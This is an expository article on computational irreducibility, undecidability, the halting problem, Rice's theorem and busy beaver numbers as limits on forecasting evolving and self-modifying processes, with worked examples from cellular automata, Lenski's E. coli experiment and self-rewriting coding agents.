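# Computational irreducibility and undecidability as limits on forecasting open-ended processes

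## Processes as computations, and the questions a forecaster can ask

Computational irreducibility and undecidability are ideas from the theory of computation that bear on how far anyone can predict a process. A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its state at a later step with substantially less work than running every step up to it. An infinite family of yes/no questions is undecidable if no single algorithm answers every question in it correctly. Both ideas come up in arguments about the long-run course of biological evolution, of learning systems without a fixed goal and of software that rewrites its own code, because these processes may be able to carry out computations of their own.

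The claim linking these ideas to forecasting is that the only way to learn the outcome of some processes is to run them. The physicist Stephen Wolfram gave this claim a general form in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985). Much of physics consists of shortcuts that find a result without tracing each step. Wolfram argued that a shortcut works when the forecaster's computation is more sophisticated than any the system can perform. If the system can act as a general-purpose computer, no forecaster has that advantage, and "no general predictive procedure is possible". In *More complex complexity*, Beckage, Kauffman and colleagues extended the claim to ecosystems and human societies, which they argued are even harder to predict than physical systems.

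How much of this is true depends on what "the outcome" means, and that takes some definitions.

### State and update rule

Here, a process has a state and an update rule. The state is everything about the process at one moment that the rule needs to produce the next state. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) sets the same condition and also requires the rule to be deterministic.

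A one-dimensional cellular automaton is a process of this kind simple enough to work by hand. It consists of an endless row of cells, each white (0) or black (1). At every step all the cells change at once, and each cell's new colour depends only on its own present colour and those of its two neighbours. In the automaton that goes by the name of Rule 30, the new value of a cell is

left + centre + right + (centre × right), keeping only the remainder after division by 2.

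Put in words: take the colour of the left neighbour, and flip it if the cell itself or its right neighbour is black. Start with a single black cell. The white cell just to its left has the values 0, 0, 1, which add up to 1, so it turns black. The black cell has 0, 1, 0 and stays black. The cell to its right has 1, 0, 0 and turns black. Every other cell has three zeros and stays white. At the next step the middle cell has 1, 1, 1, which gives 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 and a remainder of 0, so it turns white. The first four steps come out like this:

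```
step 0   0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0
step 1   0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0
step 2   0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0
step 3   0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0
step 4   1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

The rows hold 1, 3, 3, 6 and 4 black cells, which agrees with the counts in the online encyclopedia MathWorld.

The state here is the whole row. The middle cell alone is not enough to determine its next colour, because it is black at both step 0 and step 1 but then stays black after step 0 and turns white after step 1. After 300 steps the pattern has some regularity on its left side and otherwise looks random, though it was produced only by the arithmetic above.

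### Turing machines and open-ended processes

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, describes it as a box with a finite number of internal states and an infinite tape of symbols. At each step the box reads the symbol at its position. That symbol and the internal state determine what the box writes there, which internal state it enters, and whether it moves one place left or right. The machine finishes when it enters one of the internal states that mean "halt". The internal state is only part of the state as defined above, which also includes the box's position and everything on the tape.

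Every program in an ordinary programming language has an equivalent Turing machine. A process is Turing-complete if, given unlimited memory and a suitable starting state, it can carry out any computation a computer can. Programming languages such as Python have this property, and so do some cellular automata. Turing-completeness describes what a process can do from a well-chosen start, so individual runs can still be easy to forecast, as with a one-line Python program that prints a word and stops.

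In the loose sense used here, an open-ended process keeps producing new states or forms without settling down or repeating. The term comes from artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce features of living things in software, robots and chemistry. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) reports that there is no full consensus on its definition.

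One laboratory example from biology is the experiment Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve nearly identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. Every day the laboratory moves a hundredth of each culture into fresh medium, where the cells go through about 6.7 generations before the next transfer, and every 500 generations it freezes a sample (Turner, Blount and colleagues, 2023, *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*). The medium contains a little glucose, which the bacteria live on, and citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot grow on when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, cells in one flask began to grow on citrate. They released by-products that other cells in the flask then evolved to eat, and the number of limiting resources in the ecosystem rose from one to at least five. The state of that flask therefore includes the chemistry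 of the medium as well as the genomes. The experiment is still running, and *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) reported that the laboratory had frozen its samples for generation 82,500.

For software, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a single coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit code. In each round the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, and the parent rewrites its own Python code to make a new agent. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and keeps it if it runs and can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Because Python is Turing-complete, the agents' code could in principle express any computation. Eighty rounds are far too few to show that the system would never stop producing novelty.

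A self-modifying program still fits the scheme of state and rule, because the code it changes is part of the state. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the state includes the agents' code, and a loop that the agents cannot edit updates it. Zhang and colleagues fixed how that loop maintains the archive and chooses parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), successor systems also make the modification procedure editable. That procedure then becomes part of the state, and the rule is the interpreter that executes the Python code.

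Beckage and colleagues deny that anything similar works for life. They call biological evolution "non-algorithmic", arguing that no algorithm could list in advance every function that a feather or a swim bladder might come to serve. That may be true, but an update rule only has to produce the next state from the present one, and a rule for molecules would do that without containing the concept of a feather. Their argument shows that biologists lack a catalogue of possible adaptations, not that evolution follows no rule.

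Chance is a more serious complication. A simulation gets its random numbers from a generator whose starting value can be included in the state, but nobody has such a value for a flask of bacteria.

### Three kinds of question

Suppose that a forecaster knows the rule and the starting state completely. There are still three different things to ask:

1. The step-*n* question: what is the state at step *n*?
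2. The reachability question: will a state of kind X ever occur?
3. The permanence question: will property Y hold for ever?

Running the process always answers a step-*n* question, but it may take a lot of computation. Finding the middle cell of Rule 30 at step *n* by direct simulation takes on the order of *n*² cell updates, or about a trillion when *n* is a million. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered money for determining whether some method needs less than about *n* operations. Computational irreducibility concerns whether such shortcuts exist. Even where none does, a forecaster may be able to run a copy of the process on a faster machine and reach step *n* before the original does.

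A long enough run can answer a reachability question with a "yes", because if a state of kind X ever occurs, the run will come to it. If X has not occurred yet, it may still occur later, so a "no" requires an argument that covers all the steps nobody has run. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram follows several patterns in a simple cellular automaton to see whether each dies out. One is still alive after 1,000 steps but dies at step 1,017. Two others are still growing after 10 million steps, when they are 339,028 and 390,023 cells wide, and it is not known whether they will ever die out. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will halt.

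People do find such arguments in particular cases, though it can take a lot of work. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) considers Turing machines with five states and two symbols, started on a blank tape, and proves that the longest-running one that ever halts does so after 47,176,870 steps. Running a machine of this class can now show that it never halts, because any machine still going after that many steps will run forever. Establishing this bound took a computer-checked proof that had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes some of the programs the project developed, each of which recognises one type of endless behaviour and returns "unknown" for everything else. No algorithm computes the corresponding bound for machines of every size.

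A permanence question is the negation of a reachability question, since "Y will hold forever" means that a state without Y will never occur. One violation refutes the claim, but no number of steps without one confirms it. Wolfram gives a cautionary example from number theory. A standard formula's estimate of the number of primes below *n* is higher than the true count at every *n* anyone has checked. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan thought that it always would be. Mathematicians have since proved that the estimate falls below the count somewhere before 10^317, although nobody has found an explicit *n* where this happens.

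Running a process can confirm that something will hold for ever only if the process returns to an earlier state, because the rule must then repeat the same loop. A process with finitely many states must eventually do this. Rule 30 on a ring of *n* cells has only 2^*n* possible rows, and for the sizes Wolfram tested the loop had a length of roughly 2^(0.63*n*). If that trend held for 100 cells, the loop would take about 9 × 10^18 steps, or some 290 years at a billion steps a second. Real computers and real flasks are finite too, and *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability*, in Quanta Magazine, explains that only idealised systems with something infinite in them can be undecidable in the strict sense. But finiteness does not help a forecaster much when the repeat is centuries away.

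A proof can show that something will never happen. For example, on an endless row, Rule 30 started from a single black cell never dies out and never repeats a row. With black as 1 and white as 0, the white cell just outside the pattern's left edge and its two neighbors always have the values 0, 0, 1, and those at the right edge always have 1, 0, 0. The rule turns both white cells black, so the pattern grows by one cell on each side at every step.

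Some questions nest one kind inside another, and running the process may not settle them either way. Wolfram's first prize problem is whether the middle column of Rule 30 ever becomes periodic, meaning that after some step it repeats for ever. It has not done so in the first billion steps, but that does not rule out its doing so later. A long stretch of repetition would not prove that it had become periodic either, because the column is only part of the state and the rest of the row could break the pattern. In another automaton, the middle column looks random at first and then, after 251 steps, keeps a single colour for more than a million steps. Wolfram says only that it "seems" to have settled.

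Open-endedness has this nested form, since it means that after every novelty there will be another. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* reports an earlier analysis in which the fitness of Lenski's bacteria, relative to their ancestor's, rose over 50,000 generations without converging to a maximum. That result is consistent with an open-ended process, but also with one that levels off at generation ten million.

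### Why this is not chaos

Weather forecasters face a different obstacle, because small errors about the starting state of a chaotic system grow into large errors about later states. Motter and Campbell (2013) stress in *Chaos at Fifty* that a real starting state can never be known exactly. A forecaster of Rule 30 knows the starting state exactly without measuring anything, because it is a single black cell.

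Moore separated the two obstacles with a standard chaotic system, the shift map, which is easy to follow in decimals. The state is a number such as 0.3141592..., and each step multiplies it by ten and drops the whole part, which moves every digit one place to the left. A forecaster who knows only the first six decimals knows nothing about the state after six steps. Knowing all the digits makes simulation unnecessary, because the state at step *n* is the original number read from digit *n* + 1 onwards. Long-run questions are just as easy. For example, the system returns to its starting state if and only if the digits of that state repeat from the beginning.

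Moore then altered the map so that a rule rewrites a few symbols near the point before each shift. Maps of this kind can simulate any Turing machine, so whether a given starting point will ever enter a given region is undecidable, even if the starting point is known exactly. More precise measurements extend a forecast of the shift map but do not remove the undecidability in Moore's maps. Nearby starting points in his examples typically drift apart more slowly than in a chaotic system, so the maps are less chaotic by the usual measure. He also sketched a physical version, in which a single particle bounces among a finite number of curved mirrors, but it works only if the particle's starting position can encode infinitely many digits.

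Chaos, chance and undecidability may all affect the same real process, and a surprise does not reveal which of them caused it. Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025) reports that Lenski's twelve populations at first evolved in similar ways, with cells growing larger and beginning to feed sooner after each transfer. By generation 31,000, only one population had evolved the ability to use citrate. Turner and colleagues attribute this to extraordinarily rare mutations and to the population's earlier history, which had changed the cells' metabolism so that a little access to citrate became beneficial instead of harmful. Rare accidents and unrecorded details explain the surprise well enough. Attributing it to undecidability would first require showing that an evolving population can be set up to compute.

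## What the halting problem and Rice's theorem rule out

The simplest reachability question about a program is whether it will ever stop. Solving the halting problem would require a single algorithm that, given any program and any input, always correctly determines whether the program halts on that input. Turing proved that no such algorithm exists. Similar results about other kinds of process, including evolving populations, follow by translating the halting problem into questions about those processes.

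### Why no algorithm decides halting

A program is a finite text, so one program can take the text of another, or its own text, as input. Suppose that someone has written a program H that solves the halting problem. It is then easy to write a program D that takes any program text P and does this:

1. Use H to find out whether P halts when its input is P's own text.
2. If the answer is "never halts", stop. Otherwise, loop for ever.

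When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H outputs "halts" for this case and stops if H outputs "never halts". H is wrong either way, so no H can be right about every program.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, because of what it does to a table with a row for every program and a column for every program text. With invented entries, the table might begin like this:

```
        text of P1   text of P2   text of P3
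P1      halts        loops        halts
P2      loops        loops        halts
P3      halts        halts        halts

D       loops        halts        loops
```

D's row is the opposite of the diagonal that starts at the top left. D therefore behaves differently from P1 on P1's text, differently from P2 on P2's text, and so on through the list. But the list contains every program, so D would have to differ from itself.

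A weaker H can exist, one that is never wrong but sometimes gives no answer. This H gives no answer about D running on D's own text, and D never stops. Anyone who trusts H can work out that D never stops, even though H cannot give that answer. A programmer could add the case to H as a special rule, but the result would be a new program with its own D.

A family of yes/no questions is semi-decidable if some procedure confirms every "yes" in finite time, although it may run forever when the answer is "no". Whether a program halts is semi-decidable, because running a program that halts will confirm it in finite time. Whether a program never halts is not semi-decidable, because if some procedure could confirm every such case, a forecaster could run it alongside the program. One of the two would always finish, which would solve the halting problem.

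Strictly, these results apply only to programs. Extending them from "no program" to "no method" relies on the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person could work out by following a fixed procedure. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, notes that nobody can prove the thesis, because it equates an intuitive notion with a precise one. He also defends a physical version, which holds that no physical system can compute a function that Turing machines cannot. If he is right, a cleverer forecaster or a different kind of computer might get answers faster, but would still have no general method for deciding whether programs halt.

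### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem extends the result from halting to every non-trivial behavioural property of programs. A property is behavioural if it depends only on which inputs a program halts on and what it outputs for them, and non-trivial if some programs have it and some do not. "Outputs 7 for at least one input" is an example. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) lists others, such as accepting no input, or accepting exactly one, as a password checker does. For any such property, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the program has it.

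The proof is a reduction, which means that it turns any method for deciding the property into a method for deciding halting. Take the property "outputs 7 for at least one input", and let G be a program that outputs 7 whatever its input is. To find out whether a machine M halts on an input w, write a program Q that does the following with any input x:

1. Run M on w and throw away the result.
2. Run G on x and output whatever G outputs.

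If M halts on w, then Q reaches its second step and gives the same results as G, so Q has the property. If M never halts on w, then Q never outputs anything, so it lacks the property. An algorithm that could determine from Q's text whether Q has the property would therefore determine whether M halts on w, and no algorithm can do that for every M and w.

The same argument works for any behavioural property that some program G has but a program that never halts lacks. If the never-halting program has the property, as with "accepts no input", the argument applies to the opposite property, because an algorithm that decides one also decides the other with its answers swapped.

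Rice's theorem does not cover how a program is written, or what it does within a fixed number of steps. Whether a program has fewer than a hundred lines can be checked by counting them, and whether it halts within a million steps can be checked by running it. Alfonseca and colleagues omit this restriction when they write, in their work on containing superintelligent AI, that any non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable. Fox examines the same argument and concludes that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine has a given trait.

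Rice's theorem does not cover the states a process passes through, so it does not directly answer whether a variant of kind X will ever appear. That question is still undecidable in general. A process can run a program M and produce X only if M halts, so predicting X for every such process would solve the halting problem.

### An evolving population that computes

In a population of simulated organisms, each genome could be a string of symbols that spells out the tape of some Turing machine M, with M's internal state written as a letter just before the cell M is reading. Each step of M affects only the cells next to its position, so it changes at most three adjacent symbols of the string, apart from adding a blank cell (a 0) at one end when M needs more tape.

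In each generation, every organism has one child for each possible edit of this size. The edits are blind, and most of them make nonsense of the computation. The environment then removes every child except the one whose edit is on a fixed list, and the list consists of M's own instructions. If M is the machine that holds the five-state record of 47,176,870 steps, the surviving genomes begin like this:

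```
generation 0   A 0
generation 1   1 B 0
generation 2   1 1 C 0
generation 3   1 1 1 D 0
generation 4   1 1 A 1 1
generation 5   1 C 1 1 1
```

Let X be any organism that carries the letter Z, which marks M's halted state, and survives to reproduce. Children with a Z are often born, but the environment removes them unless M's instructions produced the Z. Once an organism with a Z has survived, its unedited copies survive too. So a variant of kind X becomes established if and only if M halts. For the machine above, this happens in generation 47,176,870.

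The population has inheritance, variation and selection, and its rule is deterministic because every possible edit occurs in every generation. An algorithm that could tell, for every population of this type, whether X will ever become established would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. This remains true when the environment is fixed. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other machine from a description on its tape. If the list of permitted edits comes from one universal machine, every population lives under the same rules and only the starting genome differs, but no algorithm can take an arbitrary starting genome and determine whether X will ever become established.

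The letter Z could also switch on some other gene, so X can be almost any trait that the simulation allows. But this environment is contrived, because no natural environment checks offspring against a table of instructions, and mutations do not arrive as a complete set in every generation. The construction shows that inheritance, variation and selection do not by themselves make the outcome decidable, but not that bacteria in a flask can be made to compute.

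### One algorithm for every case

Undecidability rules out only a single algorithm that always finishes and is right in every case. Programs that answer "unknown" for some machines are still possible, and so are algorithms that always give the right answer for a limited family of machines. One such algorithm now exists for five-state machines that start on a blank tape.

Calling the future of one particular evolving system undecidable is a mistake, unless the speaker means an infinite family to which that system belongs. Take one population from the family above, with its environment and starting genome fixed. Either X becomes established at some point or it never does, so either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer. The question about this population is therefore decidable in the technical sense, even if nobody knows which program is right. The same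 is true of any finite collection of populations, since some finite list contains all the right answers.

Undecidability guarantees only that every method fails on at least one member of the family, so typical members may still be easy to decide. Blanchard and colleagues report that one technique, which goes back to a program that Georgi Georgiev published in 2003, decided more than 99.87% of the five-state machines that do not simply end up in a loop.

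For a single case, the important question is whether anyone can prove the answer, because a forecaster has no reason to believe a program that just happens to print the right one.

### Truths that a theory cannot prove

A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a computer to check any proof. It is sound if everything it proves is true. The mathematician David Hilbert hoped for one such theory from which all mathematical truths would follow (Bédard, 2025, *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*). In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal theory strong enough for whole-number arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

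The halting problem gives a version of this result that applies to individual machines. Let T be a sound theory that can express statements about programs and whose proofs a computer can list. If T could prove every true statement of the form "this program never halts", a forecaster could solve the halting problem by running any given program while searching through T's proofs. Since that is impossible, some program never halts even though T cannot prove this.

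The program D from the halting proof gives an example. Let H be the procedure that searches T's proofs and outputs "never halts" if it finds a proof that the given program never halts. When D runs on its own text, it halts only if T proves that it never halts. A sound theory contains no such proof, so D runs forever, and T cannot prove that it does.

Only programs that never halt can fall into this gap, because if a program halts, a complete record of its run proves it. The gap also depends on the theory. Someone who accepts that T is sound can conclude that D never halts and add this as a new axiom, but the stronger theory then has a gap for some other program. The argument therefore shows that no single theory can settle halting for all programs, but it does not produce a program whose behaviour is beyond proof in every theory.

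Researchers have built explicit machines of this kind for ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics. Yedidia and Aaronson, in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, described one with 7,910 states. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that this machine runs for ever. Later machines are smaller and use a more direct method. They list ZFC's proofs and halt if they reach a contradiction. A proof that such a machine never halts would be a proof that ZFC is consistent, and Gödel also showed that a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. The smallest machine listed on BusyBeaverWiki's community-maintained page *Logical independence* had 432 states in August 2025 and 215 by 21 October 2026.

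Researchers designed these machines to search for contradictions. Nobody has shown that an evolving population of scientific interest encodes a question that cannot be settled in ZFC. Still, the examples show that we can't assume every true statement of the form "X will never appear" has a proof.

### The busy beaver numbers

The busy beaver function, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, shows where the boundary between provable and unprovable cases might lie. In the version that counts steps, S(*n*) is the largest number of steps taken by any *n*-state, two-symbol Turing machine that halts when started on a blank tape. For each *n* there are only finitely many such machines, so S(*n*) is a definite number.

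No algorithm computes S(*n*) for every *n*. If one did, a forecaster could run any *n*-state machine on a blank tape for S(*n*) steps and know that it would never halt if it was still running. This test already works for five-state machines, with a limit of 47,176,870 steps. A test for every *n* would solve the halting problem for blank tapes, which is also undecidable because a machine can begin by writing its own input.

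A computable upper bound on S(*n*) would also be enough to decide whether a machine halts, because we could run the machine for that many steps and see whether it had stopped. Since no general method can decide this, no such bound exists, and S(*n*) eventually exceeds every computable formula, however fast the formula grows. For the evolving populations above, this means that no computable rule of the form "if X has not appeared by generation *f*, it never will", where *f* depends on the size of the environment's rules and the starting genome, is correct for all of them.

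Individual values are another matter. The known ones are:

| States | S(*n*) | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | |
| 2 | 6 | Radó, 1962 |
| 3 | 21 | Lin, 1963 |
| 4 | 107 | Brady, 1983 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 | bbchallenge collaboration, 2024 |

Experts repeatedly underestimated which busy beaver values could be proved. In 1963 Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present". In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Allen Brady, who had solved the four-state case, predicted the next year that nobody would ever prove that this number is S(5), the maximum for five states. An online collaboration, most of whose members had no academic position, released a proof in spring 2024.

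There are about 16.7 trillion ways to write down a five-state machine. Blanchard and colleagues describe how the proof avoids most of them by filling in a machine's instructions only when its run first needs them, and by treating machines that differ only in the names of their states as one. That leaves about 181 million machines for the proof to classify. Most of the non-halting proofs use a set of configurations that includes the starting one, contains no halting one, and cannot be left by any step of the machine. Such a set proves that the machine never halts, without determining exactly which configurations it visits.

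Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them, nicknamed Skelet #1, goes through more than 5.41 × 10^51 apparently chaotic steps before it settles into an endless loop. Reaching that loop at a billion steps a second would take about 10^35 years, so the proof that it never halts came from analysing its behaviour instead of running it step by step.

The collaboration wrote the whole argument in Coq (now called Rocq), a program that checks every step of a formal proof. The check originally took about 13 hours on a laptop. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), contributors finished translating the proof into another checker, Lean, on 25 July 2026. Neither checker rules out a mistake in the definitions, but the file containing them and the main statement is only 121 lines long, so people can read it.

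If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove the value of S(215). If it could, it could also prove that the 215-state machine mentioned above never halts, by simulating the machine for S(215) steps and checking that it was still running. Scott Aaronson has conjectured that ZFC cannot prove the value of S(20) either. Nobody knows the smallest number of states for which the value is unprovable, only that it is more than five and at most 215.

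Much smaller machines encode famous unsolved problems. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A 25-state machine tests the even numbers one by one and halts if it finds a counterexample. Anyone who knew S(25) could in principle settle the conjecture by running the machine for that many steps, but S(25) is far too large for this to be practical.

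### Six states and the Antihydra

With six states, the obstacle is ordinary mathematics that nobody knows how to do. Journalist Ben Brubaker, in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*, explains that the longest halting run cannot be identified while the status of any machine is unknown, because that machine might halt later than all the others. The best-known obstacle is a machine that its discoverers call Antihydra. Its behaviour boils down to a simple calculation. Start with 8, and repeatedly multiply by 3/2, rounding down:

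8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303, ...

A running total starts at zero, rises by 2 for every even number in the sequence and falls by 1 for every odd number. Antihydra halts if and only if this total ever goes below zero. After the ten numbers above, seven of which are even, the total is 11.

If even and odd numbers came up like heads and tails, the account would rise by half a unit per step on average. The chance *r* that it ever falls one unit below its current level can be calculated from the next step, which half the time is a drop of one unit. Otherwise the account rises by two units and must then fall by three, which has probability *r*³. So *r* = ½ + ½*r*³. Apart from *r* = 1, which the upward drift rules out, the only solution between 0 and 1 is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The chance that the account ever runs out is multiplied by this factor for every unit in it. Blanchard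 and colleagues raise this factor to the power of 1,073,720,885 and get a probability of about 10^−224,394,395 that Antihydra ever halts.

That is overwhelming evidence if the coin-flip model is right, but the sequence is deterministic, and nobody can prove that its even and odd numbers stay suitably balanced. The question resembles the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously hard problem about repeatedly applying a rule that halves even numbers and triples odd numbers, then adds one to the tripled result. Blanchard and colleagues also warn that poor probabilistic models have predicted that machines were certain to halt when those machines later turned out never to halt.

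Another six-state machine halts if the two numbers in a pair are ever equal, in a sequence of pairs that begins (1, 2), (3, 1), (2, 6), (5, 4), (1, 18). Each pair (*a*, *b*) is followed by (*a* − *b*, 4*b* + 2) if *a* is at least as large as *b*, and by (2*a* + 1, *b* − *a*) otherwise. Nobody has proved that the two numbers are never equal. Nobody has shown that this puzzle or the previous one cannot be settled in ZFC, and a new idea in number theory might settle them.

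The number of undecided six-state machines keeps falling. The complete list of machines to consider has about 33 billion entries. If equivalent machines are counted as one, the number still undecided fell from 964 on 8 September 2026 to 797 on 30 September, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), whose unfinished September edition attributes much of the progress to AI solvers. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives 608 as of 30 October, or 1,303 if equivalent machines are counted separately. The undecided machines still include Antihydra and one that, by a probabilistic estimate, has a 3/5 chance of running for ever.

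The six-state record also shows that, although running a halting process eventually confirms that it halts, this can be of little help. The longest six-state run known to end, which the contributor mxdys discovered in June 2025, lasts for more steps than a tower of exponents 2^2^2^... whose height is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. No physical computer could finish this run, so the evidence that the machine halts is a proof in Coq, based on rules that skip over huge numbers of steps at a time.

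## Computational irreducibility: when no method beats running the process

A forecaster who wants only the state at step *n* can always get it by simulating *n* steps, so the halting problem is no obstacle. For a computationally irreducible process, the forecast is limited by how much computation that simulation takes, because no other method takes substantially less.

### Wolfram's claim

In his 1985 paper, Wolfram expected many chaotic systems to be irreducible even if they cannot act as general-purpose computers. He also suggested that shortcuts may be the exception in physics. As support, he noted that researchers study many systems only by simulation or exhaustive search and know few shortcuts for them.

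The gap he had in mind is large. If a pattern simply repeats, a forecaster can find its state at step 1,000,000 with work on the scale of 20 steps, because 1,000,000 has 20 binary digits. If the process is irreducible, the forecaster has to do about a million steps' worth of work, and each extra binary digit in the step number *n* doubles that.

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram based this on a broader hypothesis, the Principle of Computational Equivalence. It holds that almost all processes whose behaviour is not obviously simple "can be viewed as computations of equivalent sophistication", and that this level of sophistication is the highest there is. If so, no forecaster can do more sophisticated computations than these processes do. Wolfram concluded that practically every system is irreducible unless its behaviour is repetitive or nested (built from smaller copies of one pattern).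 He expected this to hold even for typical simple starting states.

Wolfram's principle is a conjecture, which he supports with many examples. It also doesn't distinguish between what a system can compute and how fast. All Turing-complete systems can compute the same things, but not in the same number of steps. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, give the example of checking whether a word of length *n* reads the same backwards, which takes a one-tape Turing machine on the order of *n*² steps and a two-tape machine only about *n*. Two systems can therefore be equally sophisticated in Wolfram's sense even though one needs far fewer steps for the same task.

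### A shortcut for Rule 90

Rule 90 is a cellular automaton like Rule 30, with a simpler formula. The new value of a cell is left + right, keeping only the remainder after division by 2. If the automaton starts from a single black cell, every second cell within the pattern stays white. Leaving those cells out gives these rows:

```
step 0   1
step 1   1 1
step 2   1 0 1
step 3   1 1 1 1
step 4   1 0 0 0 1
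step 5   1 1 0 0 1 1
```

Number the entries in each row from 0. Entry *k* of row *n* is black exactly when every binary 1 of *k* is also a 1 of *n*. For *n* = 1000 and *k* = 40, the binary digits are:

```
1000   1 1 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0
  40   0 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 0
```

In binary, 40 has two 1s, and 1000 has a 1 in both of those places, so entry 40 is black. The number 41 also has a 1 in the last place, where 1000 has a 0, so entry 41 is white. Simulating all 1,000 steps would take about a million cell updates, while this method compares ten pairs of digits.

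It works because each row comes from the one above by multiplication. Write a row as a polynomial in which the coefficient of *x*^*k* is entry *k*. Multiplying by *x* shifts every entry one place, so multiplying by 1 + *x* adds each entry to its neighbour, which is what Rule 90 does. Row *n* is therefore (1 + *x*)^*n*, with only the remainders after division by 2. Under that arithmetic (1 + *x*)² = 1 + 2*x* + *x*² is just 1 + *x*², squaring again gives 1 + *x*⁴, and so on. Since 1000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, row 1000 is

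(1 + *x*^512)(1 + *x*^256)(1 + *x*^128)(1 + *x*^64)(1 + *x*^32)(1 + *x*^8).

The product is the sum of all the terms formed by picking either the 1 or the power of *x* from each bracket. Exactly one selection gives *x*^40, namely *x*^32 times *x*^8, and none gives *x*^41. Each of the 2⁶ = 64 selections gives a different power, so the row contains 64 black cells.

Wolfram gives the same type of shortcut for Rule 60, which draws the same triangle without the white gaps. He feeds the digits of a cell's position into another small cellular automaton, which finds the cell's colour in about as many steps as there are digits. It can find the colour of a cell after a million steps of Rule 60 in about 20 steps.

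Unlike such rules, Rule 30 has a product in its formula, centre × right, so its rows do not come from multiplying by a fixed polynomial. The method therefore fails for Rule 30, but this does not rule out other methods.

### A definition that works

Zwirn and Delahaye tried to turn the phrase "no shortcut" into mathematics and found that the obvious readings fail.

Computational irreducibility should not be defined by requiring a forecaster to pass through exactly the same states as the process. A program could simulate Rule 30 with black and white swapped, then swap them back at the end. It would never visit any of Rule 30's states, but it would do all of the work, so it would not be a shortcut. As with undecidability, the definition also has to concern programs that work for every *n*, because for any single case some program just prints the right answer.

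Let *f*(*n*) be the state at step *n*, or any other function of a whole number. Zwirn and Delahaye consider enumerating programs, which write out *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on in order before they reach *f*(*n*). A plain simulation is one example. A program *approximates* an enumerating program if it writes out data *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on along the way, and some fixed converter can turn these into *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on in far less time per value than the fastest enumerating program takes on average. The function *f* is irreducible if every program that computes *f*(*n*) for all *n* approximates an enumerating program.

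They then prove that no program beats simulation when *f* is irreducible:

1. Take any program M that computes *f*(*n*) for every *n*. Since *f* is irreducible, M writes out *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on.
2. Change M so that it pauses after each *r*ᵢ, runs the converter, writes down *f*(*i*) and carries on. Call the result M′.
3. M′ is an enumerating program, so it cannot be substantially faster than the fastest one.
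4. All the pauses together take up a negligible part of the running time, so M takes about as long as M′. M is therefore not substantially faster than simulation either.

The definition had to be changed because no converter could be far quicker than the fastest enumerating program on Rule 30. Writing out row *n* already takes about 2*n* steps, roughly what that program spends on a row. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, allows the converter to take about as long as the average time per value, and shows that the theorem still holds up to a constant factor. He also distinguishes functions that are irreducible at every *n* from those that are irreducible only at infinitely many *n*. For example, a function that equals 1 at every even number and matches an irreducible function at the odd ones is of the second type.

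Even the repaired definition may be too strict, because it covers slow programs as well as fast ones. A program could compute the cells of row *n* one at a time, tracing each back to the starting row and recomputing whatever it needs, so that it stores only a few cells of each earlier row at any moment. This program does not appear to approximate an enumerating program, so Rule 30 would fail the definition merely because such a slow program exists. Restricting the definition to reasonably fast programs might solve the problem.

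### Which processes might be irreducible

Zwirn and Delahaye sorted some of the 256 elementary cellular automata (which have two colours and nearest-neighbour rules) by how hard it is to find row *n* starting from a single black cell.

| Examples | Work to simulate *n* steps | Work to find row *n* directly |
|---|---|---|
| Rules 0, 4, 8, 12 | about *n* | constant |
| Rules 2, 6, 16, 24 | about *n* | about *n* |
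| Rules 18, 26, 90, 158 | about *n*² | about *n* |
| Rules 30, 110 | about *n*² | unknown |

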